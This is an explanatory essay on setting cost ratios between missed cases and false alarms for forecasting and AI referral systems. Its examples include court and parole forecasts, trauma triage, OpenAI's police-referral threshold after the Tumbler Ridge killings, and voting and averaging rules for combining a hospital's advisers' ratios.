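The criminologist Richard Berk asks officials for a cost ratio before he fits a forecasting model. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2018) describes the two errors in one such forecast. A court may hold defendants needlessly, or release some whom it should have restrained.

*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) used a ratio of 10 to 1 for offenders under supervision in Philadelphia, so failing to identify a future killer counted as much as ten false alarms. Only about one offender in a hundred was charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, so a model that treated the errors equally could be 99% accurate by forecasting that nobody would be. A ratio of 10 to 1 lowers the predicted probability at which the model flags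 someone from 50% to 9.1%, and the model begins to flag some offenders.

Berk checks whether a model matches the ratio by comparing the totals of the two errors. At 10 to 1, he looks for about ten false positives for every false negative. This ratio of totals differs from R in the earlier sections. The hospital's system A makes 10 unneeded referrals for every miss and system B makes 80, yet at R = 20 they cost the same. R describes a trade between the two errors, while the totals also depend on how well the system distinguishes cases and how many of them need referral.

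An official who is asked "How many false alarms would you accept for each miss?" may think of total false alarms and total misses. Asking about a change is safer: "Would you accept 20 more unneeded referrals to prevent one more miss?"

Even a well-worded question can produce numbers that are hard to believe. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results and detection of ductal carcinoma in situ*, asked 479 women how many false alarms would be reasonable for each life that screening saved. Of these, 63% accepted 500 or more and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. Some may have meant it, but others may have been refusing to weigh any number of false alarms against a life, in which case their answer isn't a ratio. Respondents also faced no consequences for accepting a high number in a survey.

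One way to check a manager's stated cost ratio is to ask what risk they would tolerate, which also implies a ratio. A manager who would tolerate a 5% risk of a miss on a case the AI keeps has a ratio of 19, while one who would tolerate 1% has a ratio of 99. Many people would call both risks "small" without noticing that they differ fivefold. If the stated and implied ratios disagree, neither is ready to use in a metric.

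### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, participants choose between two options that differ in the numbers of both errors, instead of stating a ratio directly. Researchers vary the options until the choice changes. In the hospital, someone who prefers B to A has an R above 20. Researchers could then offer the same person a third system with one miss and 340 unneeded referrals a week. It prevents two more misses than B but adds 100 unneeded referrals, or 50 for each miss prevented. If that person still prefers B, their R is between 20 and 50.

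Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) used this approach in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis when Colorectal Cancer Screening by CT Colonography*. They recruited 75 patients and 50 professionals, who chose between a standard bowel scan and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan's sensitivity to cancer was ten percentage points higher, but it gave more false alarms. About two people in 1,000 had cancer, so the enhanced scan would find one extra cancer for every 5,000 people screened.

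| Group | Largest rise in the false-alarm rate that the typical participant accepted | False alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 25 points | 1,250 |
| All participants | 45 points | 2,250 |
| Patients | 85 points | 4,250 |

Patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals. The professionals may have accepted fewer because they knew more about the follow-up tests, or because they were thinking of their own workload. The results are consistent with either explanation.

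It also included polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. For a ten-point gain in finding these, the typical participant accepted a 15-point rise in false alarms, or about six false alarms per extra polyp. The rise participants accepted for cancer was three times as large in percentage points but 375 times as large in false alarms per case found, mostly because polyps are far more common than cancers. If participants were responding to the percentages without converting them to numbers of people, much of the 2,250 comes from the arithmetic and not from their values. Designers can reduce this risk by describing the options as numbers of people.

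Some participants make the same choice at every false-alarm rate they are offered, as 30 of the 122 people in the cancer analysis did. Leaving them out would remove the people with the most extreme views, but keeping them makes the average depend on a guess about the rate at which they would have switched.

### Working backwards from targets and decisions

Past decisions avoid the problem of hypothetical answers because they had real consequences. They have a different weakness, which trauma triage in the United States illustrates. Ambulance crews decide at the scene whether to take an injured person to a major trauma centre. Under-triage means taking a seriously injured patient elsewhere, and over-triage means taking a patient to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The American College of Surgeons' usual targets are at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

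In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines for Identifying Seriously Injured Persons*, Newgard, Fu and colleagues (2016) found that 3.1% of injured patients had serious injuries. The national criteria of the time identified 66.2% of these patients and wrongly selected 12.2% of the others. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

| Policy | Serious injuries missed | Unneeded trips to a trauma centre |
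|---|---|---|
| Take nobody | 31 | 0 |
| Criteria as measured in 2016 | 10.5 | 118 |
| Meet both targets exactly | 1.6 | 339 |
| Take everyone | 0 | 969 |

Meeting the targets costs less than taking nobody if R is above about 12, and less than taking everyone if R is below about 406. The targets alone are compatible with any ratio in that range, but comparing them with the measured criteria narrows it. Moving from those criteria to the targets would prevent about nine misses and add 221 unneeded trips, or about 25 for each miss prevented. The targets are therefore an improvement only if a miss is at least 25 times as bad as an unneeded trip.

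The people who applied the criteria did not necessarily have a ratio below 25. They may have agreed with the College but been unable to tell patients apart well enough at the roadside. Recorded decisions reflect what people want, but also what they can do, how many beds or staff they have, and who they expect will blame them. For the same reason, the tuberculosis doctors in the first section may not have held the ratio of between 1 and 4 that their treatment decisions implied.

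The definition of a target can matter as much as its size. In the table, over-triage is a share of the patients without serious injuries, but trauma centres often calculate it as a share of the patients for whom they called out the trauma team. If the 35% target applied to the patients whom crews took to a trauma centre, it would allow only about 16 unneeded trips per 1,000 patients instead of 339.

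### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

OpenAI has never published a cost ratio for reporting its users to the police, but it has had to act as though it had one. In June 2025, its software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff considered whether to ban the user and whether to alert the police. They decided only to ban the account. *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026.

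OpenAI explained the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's threshold required. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria allow referral even if a user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

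OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process in which software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This process has at least two thresholds, one for showing a conversation to staff and another for showing it to the police, and each implies its own cost ratio. A reviewer who reads "credible" as a 50% chance of violence applies an R of 1, and one who reads it as 5% applies an R of 19.

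### What 200 referrals reveal

In *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post did not include the countries or agencies involved, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of referrals that led to arrests.

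A count of referrals is compatible with almost any ratio. Consider two invented companies:

| | Referrals | Needed | Unneeded | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 200 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Second company | 200 | 10 | 190 | 1 |

Two companies could publish the same number of reports even if one has many dangerous users and reports only the clearest cases, while the other has few and reports people on slight evidence.

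Even the full table would give only a rough idea of the ratio. As in the hospital, someone would have to check the cases closest to the threshold and establish which dangers were real. A successful referral can look just like a false alarm, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. For example, OpenAI's post linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son. According to Rijo, he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

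Comparing police referrals with other kinds of report doesn't help either. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US child-exploitation tipline in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of the police referrals. This doesn't mean that OpenAI considers violence less serious, because US law requires companies to report child exploitation material they know about but only permits them to report a threat to someone's life, as Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. The two kinds of case may also differ greatly in how common they are and how easy to recognise.

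OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that the first is due in early 2027. To help estimate the ratio, it would have to include how many cases staff investigated but did not refer, what the police concluded about the referrals, and how many misses were discovered later. Auditing misses has a drawback, because to find out what happened to people it chose not to report, OpenAI would have to watch them for longer.

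### The argument for reporting more

The safety case for reporting more readily is that an unneeded report may lead to a frightening visit from the police, while a missed one may lead to several deaths. Few people would put the ratio of the second harm to the first as low as 19, let alone 1. A rule that requires a stated target, method and date will also miss attackers who don't write their plans down, which is the reason OpenAI gives for relaxing it.

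Police can also combine a report with information the company lacks. A conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI's staff may look different to an officer who knows there have been guns in the house. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told 620 CKRM that the government needed to understand which conversations the police are "currently blind to".

Van Dort objects that the present law leaves the public dependent on each company's discretion over which threats to report. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, told paNOW that a clear legal threshold would protect Canadians, and would shield companies from privacy complaints because they would only be following the law. Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide what to pass on. In the formula, this screening raises R by making an unneeded report less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold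 for sending reports to the tipline.

### The argument for reporting less

The privacy case against a legal duty to report begins with how little a violent conversation reveals. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that people ask chatbots for help with crime novels, act out games and vent their frustrations. Professionals find threats hard to assess even when they can look at a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and an AI company has only fragments of text. If the law required it to report threats, it would have good reason to send anything doubtful to the police, who would have to find the missing context themselves.

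An unneeded report can do much more harm than an awkward visit. Van Dort, who favours mandatory reporting, accepts that the arrival of police can startle people and escalate into serious harm. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a duty to report would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and companies would then monitor nearly everything people write. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares this to having Google read and report on emails. The digital-rights group EFF, criticising European plans to scan private messages for child abuse, argues that with billions of messages and a false positive rate above 90%, millions of innocent messages would be flagged.

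Some of the harm falls on people who are never reported. Diab expects users to stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot if they believe anything they say could bring the police. This harm comes from the policy as a whole, so a metric that assigns a fixed cost to each unneeded report misses it.

A report to police may also achieve less than expected. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2026), Eby said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings. But Diab notes that police already knew the attacker well, had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and had seized guns there that their lawful owner later petitioned to get back.

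An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose staff review 100,000 users a year, ten of whom will attack someone. A strict rule reports 200 people, including three attackers, and a looser rule reports 5,000, including eight. The looser rule identifies five more attackers but adds 4,795 unneeded reports, or 959 for each additional attacker. If the police can stop only one in five of the attackers reported to them, the looser rule adds 4,795 unneeded reports for each additional attack prevented. It is then the better choice for someone who considers an attack 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded report, but not for someone who considers it 1,000 times as bad.

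Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts: how well staff can pick out attackers, how often police can act on a report, and what happens to the people they visit. If Van Dort's experts could dismiss 90% of the unneeded reports without losing an attacker, only about 480 would reach the police for each attack prevented. Diab doubts they could, because they would read the same fragments, and the company would still have to scan everyone's conversations to supply them. The law professor Emily Laidlaw, also speaking to 620 CKRM, thought a legal standard would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI says it already had.

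### What one disaster should change

The deaths in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 are a poor reason to raise R, unless the company had set it too low to begin with, because everyone already knew that a mass shooting is a terrible harm. An attack can, however, justify changing the estimate of how dangerous similar accounts are.

The size of that change depends on how much the company already knew. Suppose OpenAI had followed 10,000 similar accounts and ten of the users had attacked someone. One more attacker would raise the estimated risk from 0.10% to 0.11%. If it had followed only 1,000 accounts and found one attacker, a second would double the estimate to 0.2%. A company with fewer records should change its estimate more after an attack, but it should also be less confident in the new estimate.

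A disaster can also expose faults unrelated to the cost ratio. A rule that requires a target, means and timing is a crude measure of danger, and a better one might identify more attackers without increasing the number of people reported. O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Lowering the threshold for calling the police would not have corrected that failure of detection.

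Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it, not by hindsight. This is a fair standard for blame but less useful for setting the threshold, because staff can faithfully follow a process whose threshold is wrong.

Legal pressure may push the company's own ratio toward reporting users to the police. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). A user who gets an unnecessary visit from the police is much less likely to attract publicity or win damages. A company that counts only its own losses could therefore report more people than the public would want.

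The most useful evidence would come from accounts the public hasn't heard of. According to Diab, OpenAI agreed to review past cases under its new criteria. It already knows that those criteria would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and it could now count how many other people they would have caught and how many of those went on to hurt someone. Few people would object to 50 additional reports, but 50,000 would make the new criteria much harder to justify.

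## Combining conflicting cost ratios into one rule

People who think carefully about the same two errors can still arrive at very different cost ratios. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people to choose repeatedly between pairs of cancer classifiers until their choices gave a ratio for each person. The ratios ran from about 1.8 to 31, although the top figure is rough because the search stopped at a tolerance of five percentage points. All ten thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none was fully confident about how much worse.

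Suppose the hospital asks each of five advisers for a cost ratio, R. As before, a referral costs 1 only if it was unneeded, so system A has the lower cost when R is below 20, and system B does when R is above 20.

| Adviser | R | Referral threshold | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | 4 | 20% | A |
| Ward manager | 10 | 9.1% | A |
| Surgeon | 15 | 6.3% | A |
| Patients' representative | 60 | 1.6% | B |
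| Ethics adviser | 200 | 0.5% | B |

### What the advisers disagree about

All five would refer a case with more than a 20% chance of needing a human, and none would refer one with less than a 0.5% chance. They disagree only about the cases in between. Suppose the hospital also tries an AI with an adjustable threshold and well-calibrated probabilities, which sorts a week's 1,000 cases like this:

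| Chance of needing a human | Cases | Cases that need one | Advisers who would refer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | All five |
| 15% | 60 | 9 | All but the finance manager |
| 8% | 50 | 4 | Surgeon, patients' representative, ethics adviser |
| 4% | 100 | 4 | Patients' representative, ethics adviser |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | Ethics adviser |
| About 0.2% | 540 | 1 | None |

The dispute covers 410 cases, of which 19 need a human.

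Part of the disagreement may be about facts. Suppose the finance manager and the ethics adviser both consider an uncorrected miss 200 times as bad as an unneeded referral, but the finance manager believes that staff correct 98% of misses before harm occurs. The finance manager's ratio is then 200 × 0.02, or 4. An audit of kept cases could settle that disagreement, so the hospital should look for such differences before it combines the ratios.

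### Referring every disputed case

If the AI acts where the advisers agree and sends every disputed case to staff, the hospital adopts the ethics adviser's ratio of R = 200. Staff receive every case above 0.5%, as the ethics adviser wanted, and the other four opinions make no difference, even though the rule looks neutral because a human decides the disputed cases. Likewise, if the AI keeps every disputed case, the hospital adopts the finance manager's ratio of 4.

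Any rule about how many advisers must favour a referral amounts to choosing one adviser's ratio:

| Advisers who must favour referral | Effective R | Referrals | Missed | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 460 | 1 | 411 |
| Two | 60 | 260 | 3 | 213 |
| Three | 15 | 160 | 7 | 117 |
| Four | 10 | 110 | 11 | 71 |
| All five | 4 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines the same family of voting rules, from requiring one vote to requiring all of them, for AI agents that sometimes vote wrongly. The best number of votes to require depends on the relative harm of the two errors, so a committee can't avoid setting a cost ratio by using a voting rule.

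Referral under the compromise isn't neutral, even though staff decided everything before the AI arrived. It takes staff time from other patients, and 460 referrals are more than the 320 that the hospital's single reviewer could handle in a week, even before fatigue. The earlier practice may still be a good argument for caution. The rule is also very sensitive to who takes part. A sixth adviser with a ratio of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1%, and the AI would then refer all 1,000 cases.

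### Averages and the choice of unit

The hospital could take every opinion into account by averaging the ratios. But there are several ways to average, and they don't all lead to the same choice of system.

| Method | Combined R | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 57.8 | B |
| Geometric mean | 23.5 | B |
| Median | 15 | A |
| Mean of the thresholds | 12.3 | A |
| Mean of the inverse ratios, turned back into a ratio | 11.4 | A |

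An inverse ratio is the harm of an unneeded referral as a fraction of the harm of a miss. The finance manager's is 1/4 and the ethics adviser's is 1/200. Inverting the ratios doesn't change the five opinions, but it changes which adviser can decide the result alone. When the hospital averages the original ratios, the ethics adviser's 200 adds 40 to the mean, so B wins even if the other four all answer zero. When it averages the inverse ratios, the finance manager's 1/4 adds 1/20 to the mean, so the combined ratio, which is the inverse of that mean, stays below 20 and A wins whatever the others answer.

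The two averages rest on different assumptions about how to compare harms between people. The mean of the ratios treats an unneeded referral as equally bad for all five advisers, while the mean of the inverse ratios treats a miss that way. The advisers' answers support neither assumption, because an adviser who gives a ratio of 4 could think both errors are mild or both are terrible.

Combining conflicting cost ratios raises what economists and philosophers call the problem of interpersonal comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid this result unless those feelings can also be compared between people.

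The hospital could look for a harm that the advisers agree on and use it as a common unit. Suppose the finance manager thinks an unneeded referral is as bad as making a patient in pain wait one hour, and a miss as bad as four hours. The ethics adviser puts the two at 0.05 and 10 hours. Their hours add up to 14 for a miss and 1.05 for an unneeded referral, so the combined ratio is 13.3. The mean of their separate ratios, 4 and 200, would be 102. The method works only if both advisers consider an hour's wait in pain equally bad, but that is easier to discuss than a bare ratio.

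### Minimising the largest loss

Another approach, *minimax regret*, is to find the largest loss that any adviser expects from each system, then choose the system for which that loss is smallest. The table shows how much each adviser thinks the hospital would lose per week if it bought the system they reject.

| Adviser | Preferred system | Loss in unneeded referrals | Loss in missed referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
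| Finance manager | A | 112 | 28 |
| Ward manager | A | 70 | 7 |
| Surgeon | A | 35 | 2.3 |
| Patients' representative | B | 280 | 4.7 |
| Ethics adviser | B | 1,260 | 6.3 |

Measured in unneeded referrals, the largest loss is 1,260 if the hospital buys A and 112 if it buys B, so it should buy B. Measured in missed referrals, the largest loss is 6.3 with A and 28 with B, so it should buy A. The unit matters even when the hospital is unsure of a single ratio. In the earlier example, where managers placed R between 15 and 30, B looked safer because the possible loss was 35 unneeded referrals with B and 70 with A. Measured in missed referrals, both losses are 2.3, so B is no safer than A.

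The geometric mean avoids this problem because inverting all the ratios inverts the result. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, recommend it for groups whose members set aside their own preferences and act as one. They cite a proof by Aczél and Saaty that only the geometric mean returns the shared answer when everyone agrees, scales in proportion to the ratios, gives consistent results for inverted ratios, and lets each answer make its own separate contribution to the result. With an odd number of people, the median meets all of these conditions except the last.

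Extreme answers still have a large effect on the geometric mean. In Forman and Peniwati's example, two people think one option is twice as good as another, and a third thinks it is 99 times worse. By the geometric mean of their answers, it is 2.9 times worse. At the hospital, the finance manager could lower the geometric mean from 23.5 to 19.3 by claiming a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and the hospital would then buy A instead of B.

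### Why the median wins majority votes

The median of the five ratios is the surgeon's 15, and a majority will vote to keep it over any other ratio. The surgeon, the patients' representative and the ethics adviser will vote for 15 over anything lower, and the surgeon, the ward manager and the finance manager will vote for it over anything higher.

Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948 for *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in one line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, notes that Black expected to find such preferences in votes on numerical quantities, such as the school-leaving age. With an even number of voters, the two middle options can tie, and the chair has to decide. If the hospital added a sixth adviser with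 a ratio of 25, it would face such a tie, because the two middle ratios would be on opposite sides of 20.

Preferences over referral thresholds are single-peaked if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated and reviewers don't tire. Lowering the threshold adds cases that are less and less likely to need a human. The surgeon considers each extra case worth referring until that likelihood falls to 6.3%, and thinks referring any case below that makes things worse. The surgeon's best threshold is therefore 6.3%, and thresholds get steadily worse the further they are from it in either direction.

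Fatigue can break this pattern. If attention drops quickly and then levels off, a moderate number of referrals may be worse than few or many. A poor compromise between two systems can also break it. The third vendor's system from an earlier section, with 8 misses and 150 unneeded referrals, lies between A and B, but anyone whose cost ratio is between 18 and 25 would rank it below both.

The median adviser's favourite still wins in these cases. Every adviser's cost is R times the misses plus the unneeded referrals, so the preference between any two systems changes at only one value of R. Both advisers with higher ratios therefore agree with the surgeon if the surgeon prefers the system with fewer misses, and both with lower ratios agree if the surgeon prefers the one with fewer unneeded referrals. Economists call such preferences *single-crossing*. The argument holds only if the advisers accept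 the same error counts, which they may not do if they disagree about which cases needed a human.

### Exaggeration

Averaging estimates gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes how one expert can end up deciding the result alone when the experts know their estimates will be averaged and each wants the result to match their own view.

Suppose the hospital's form accepts ratios from 1 to 200 and the hospital takes the mean. The three advisers with the lowest ratios write 1 and the ethics adviser writes 200. The patients' representative can then write 97, which makes the mean exactly 60, the ratio that adviser wants. None of the five can bring the mean closer to their preferred ratio by changing only their own answer. If the form accepts ratios up to 1,000, the ethics adviser can write 996 while the other four write 1, and the mean is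 200, so whoever sets the form's upper limit determines which adviser gets the ratio they want.

With the median, the result would still be 15 even if the ethics adviser wrote a million. The patients' representative could change it only by writing a number below 15, which would move it away from the ratio they want. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules in which people with single-peaked preferences report only their favourite option. He proved that any such rule that treats everyone alike, is efficient and never rewards a false report must take the median of the votes, possibly with some fixed ballots added, but fewer than there are voters. Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, found that single-crossing preferences also allow rules of this kind.

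An organisation can openly build in caution by adding fixed ballots. If the hospital adds two ballots at 100, the median of the seven numbers is 60 and it buys B. If it adds four ballots at 1,000 instead, the median is 200, the highest of the advisers' ratios, so this is the same as the rule that refers every disputed case. Advisers therefore gain nothing by answering dishonestly under either the plain median or a very cautious rule, and the hospital needs some other reason to choose between the two.

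Advisers who can't settle on one number could give a range. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) extends median rules to ranges. A simple version takes the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits. If these were 10 and 25, the range would include 20, so the advisers' views wouldn't clearly favour either system.

### Strong feelings and unequal stakes

The median does not depend on how far the other answers are from the middle. This protects it from exaggeration, but an adviser who sincerely answers 200 also has no more effect than one who answers 16. Three advisers who slightly prefer A can outvote two who think A would be a disaster.

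Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total benefit is highest when each person's voting weight is proportional to their stake in the decision (as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Patients suffer most of the harm from missed referrals, while unneeded referrals burden staff and other waiting patients. If the patients' representative had three votes, the weighted median would be 60 and the hospital would buy B. Adding two more patients with the same view to the panel would have the same effect, so the panel's membership can matter more than the formula.

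But measuring people's stakes requires comparing them with one another, which the median avoids. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for setting numerical limits on AI systems because they reduce the influence of outliers and strategic votes. The paper also accepts that people affected to different degrees may deserve different weights, and suggests settling those weights democratically, for instance through a council that takes expert advice. Someone still has to appoint the council, but its members can discuss who bears which harm without knowing which vendor will benefit.

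### Capping missed referrals

Some groups may find it easier to agree on a limit for one type of error than on a cost ratio. The *Neyman–Pearson* approach keeps that error within the limit and makes the other as small as possible. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends it for medical screening, where people struggle to put a cost on harms such as anxiety and pain. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) proposes a similar score for factory inspection, the largest reduction in manual checks that keeps missed defects below a target. One of its tests shows that a system can have an F1 of 0.995 and still fail the factory's requirements.

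If the hospital allows at most ten misses a week, both A and B qualify and it should buy A, which makes fewer unneeded referrals. If the limit is between three and nine, it has to buy B. For the adjustable AI, the five advisers would choose caps of 20, 11, 7, 3 and 1, so they still disagree, but about the number of misses instead of the cost ratio. The median cap is seven, which again is the surgeon's choice.

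A cap also implies a cost ratio. To stay at seven misses, the adjustable AI must refer the 8% cases but not the 4% cases, which is right for any R between 11.5 and 24. In their fraud experiments, Alves and colleagues converted a limit on one kind of error into an equivalent ratio of 17.5, then also tested a fifth of that ratio and five times it.

Unlike a fixed R, a fixed cap on the number of misses implies a different cost ratio when the caseload changes. If the hospital's caseload doubled, it would have to refer most of the 4% cases too to stay at seven misses, which implies an R of 24. Capping the share of needed referrals that the AI misses, rather than the number, would avoid this problem.

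Caps can also conflict. If the patients' representative insists on at most three misses and the finance manager on at most 200 referrals, no setting of the adjustable AI will satisfy both, because getting down to three misses takes 260 referrals. People also tend to set strict limits. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) did so consistently when setting fairness limits for an AI system, although they didn't agree on the numbers. The hospital should therefore show its advisers the consequences of each cap. For example, going from seven misses to three adds 96 unneeded referrals, or 24 for each miss prevented.

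Finally, a cap needs a safety margin. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* points out that a classifier that converges on the best rule as data accumulate isn't guaranteed to meet the cap when trained on a limited sample. The number of misses also varies by chance. If the AI averages seven misses a week and they occur at random, it will exceed seven in about 40% of weeks. To exceed seven in only 5% of weeks, it would have to average about four.

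### Separate ratios for different cases

The advisers may give different ratios because they have different cases in mind. The finance manager may be thinking about transport home, and the ethics adviser about resuscitation. In this invented example, the hospital asks about two kinds of question separately:

| Adviser | Single ratio | Practical arrangements | Treatment and discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
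| Finance manager | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Ward manager | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Surgeon | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Patients' representative | 60 | 8 | 120 |
| Ethics adviser | 200 | 15 | 300 |

Overall, the highest single ratio is 50 times the lowest, but the gap is only 7.5-fold for practical arrangements and 12-fold for treatment and discharge. If the crossover between A and B were a ratio of 20 for both kinds of question, all five advisers would choose A for practical arrangements and B for treatment and discharge. Real disagreements will seldom disappear so completely. Even so, most participants in *I think this is fair* chose different fairness measures for different features of the data, and Bachmann and colleagues recommend a separate decision for each use of an AI system.

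Voting becomes harder with more than one ratio. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result doesn't extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension. Suppose the hospital is comparing three other systems:

| System | Missed treatment questions | Missed discharge questions | Unneeded referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 300 |
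| Z | 5 | 3 | 100 |

Three voters each care about only one of the columns, and each picks a different one. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever system the hospital buys, a majority would rather have one of the others. Caplin and Nalebuff show that, under certain conditions on how opinions are distributed, the average voter's favourite can't lose if a change requires a 64% majority. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority to overturn an agreed set of ratios.

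The advisers could also vote on each ratio separately and take the median each time. This works well if an adviser's preferred ratio for treatment questions doesn't depend on the ratio for practical arrangements. But the same reviewers handle both kinds of question, so if the hospital refers many more transport questions, an adviser may reasonably want to change the threshold for treatment.

### Bargaining

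The advisers could negotiate instead of voting. The result would then depend on what happens if they fail to agree.

| Adviser | Never refer | System A | System B | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager (R = 4) | 200 | 140 | 252 | 950 |
| Ethics adviser (R = 200) | 10,000 | 2,100 | 840 | 950 |

Suppose staff keep handling every case until the advisers reach a deal. The ethics adviser prefers this arrangement to A and will veto A, but all five advisers prefer B to it. If the AI is already running without referrals, the finance manager prefers this to B and will veto B, but all five prefer A to it. A manager who switches the AI on before the talks begin has therefore largely decided the outcome in favour of A.

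By bargaining, people can still find solutions that no formula would. B sends staff 147 more cases a week than A, which adds about 37 hours of work. The finance manager might accept B if another department paid for those hours. The patients' representative might accept fewer referrals about transport in return for more about treatment. Such deals are fairest when the people who bear the harm take part, because five advisers could otherwise save staff time by harming patients who have no say.

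### Who sets the ratio and when it changes

A formula cannot determine whose harm matters more, so the hospital needs an identifiable group of people to choose the ratio and be accountable for it. Bakalar and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The organisation lists the costs and benefits for each group, decides openly how to trade them off, and then checks that the system follows that trade-off in practice. They assign the second step to the people responsible for the product and its policies, with advice from experts and those affected. Engineers can do the third step.

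This division also shows what has gone wrong when someone complains. Suppose the group chooses R = 15. If an audit of cases near the threshold shows that the AI is running at R = 9, engineers should correct it without reopening the debate about values. If the AI is running at 15 and patients still object, they disagree with the ratio, and the group that chose it should respond.

The group should choose its method before it sees the vendors' results. Once members know that A and B tie at 20, anyone who wants B can argue for the mean and anyone who wants A can argue for the median. The group should also publish each member's ratio, the unit, whether needed referrals count as a cost, and the result at other plausible ratios. Pollack and colleagues did part of this for kidney allocation by plotting how many hard-to-place kidneys their models found, and how many others the models diverted unnecessarily,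 over a range of values for the preference parameter. They then used 0.5 for their main results, which treats saving a kidney as twice as important as keeping to the waiting list. A transplant authority that disagreed with that weighting could choose another point on the curve.

Bakalar and colleagues argue that such decisions need regular review because both systems and ideas of fairness change. The hospital could schedule a review, perhaps once a year, and list in advance what would justify an earlier one. A staff shortage would justify an early review, because each wasted quarter of an hour then does more harm and R should fall. So would evidence that patients can't reverse a type of decision that staff had thought reversible, in which case R should rise. A new version of the AI that makes fewer mistakes would not be a reason to change R, because each missed referral would still do the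 patient as much harm as before.
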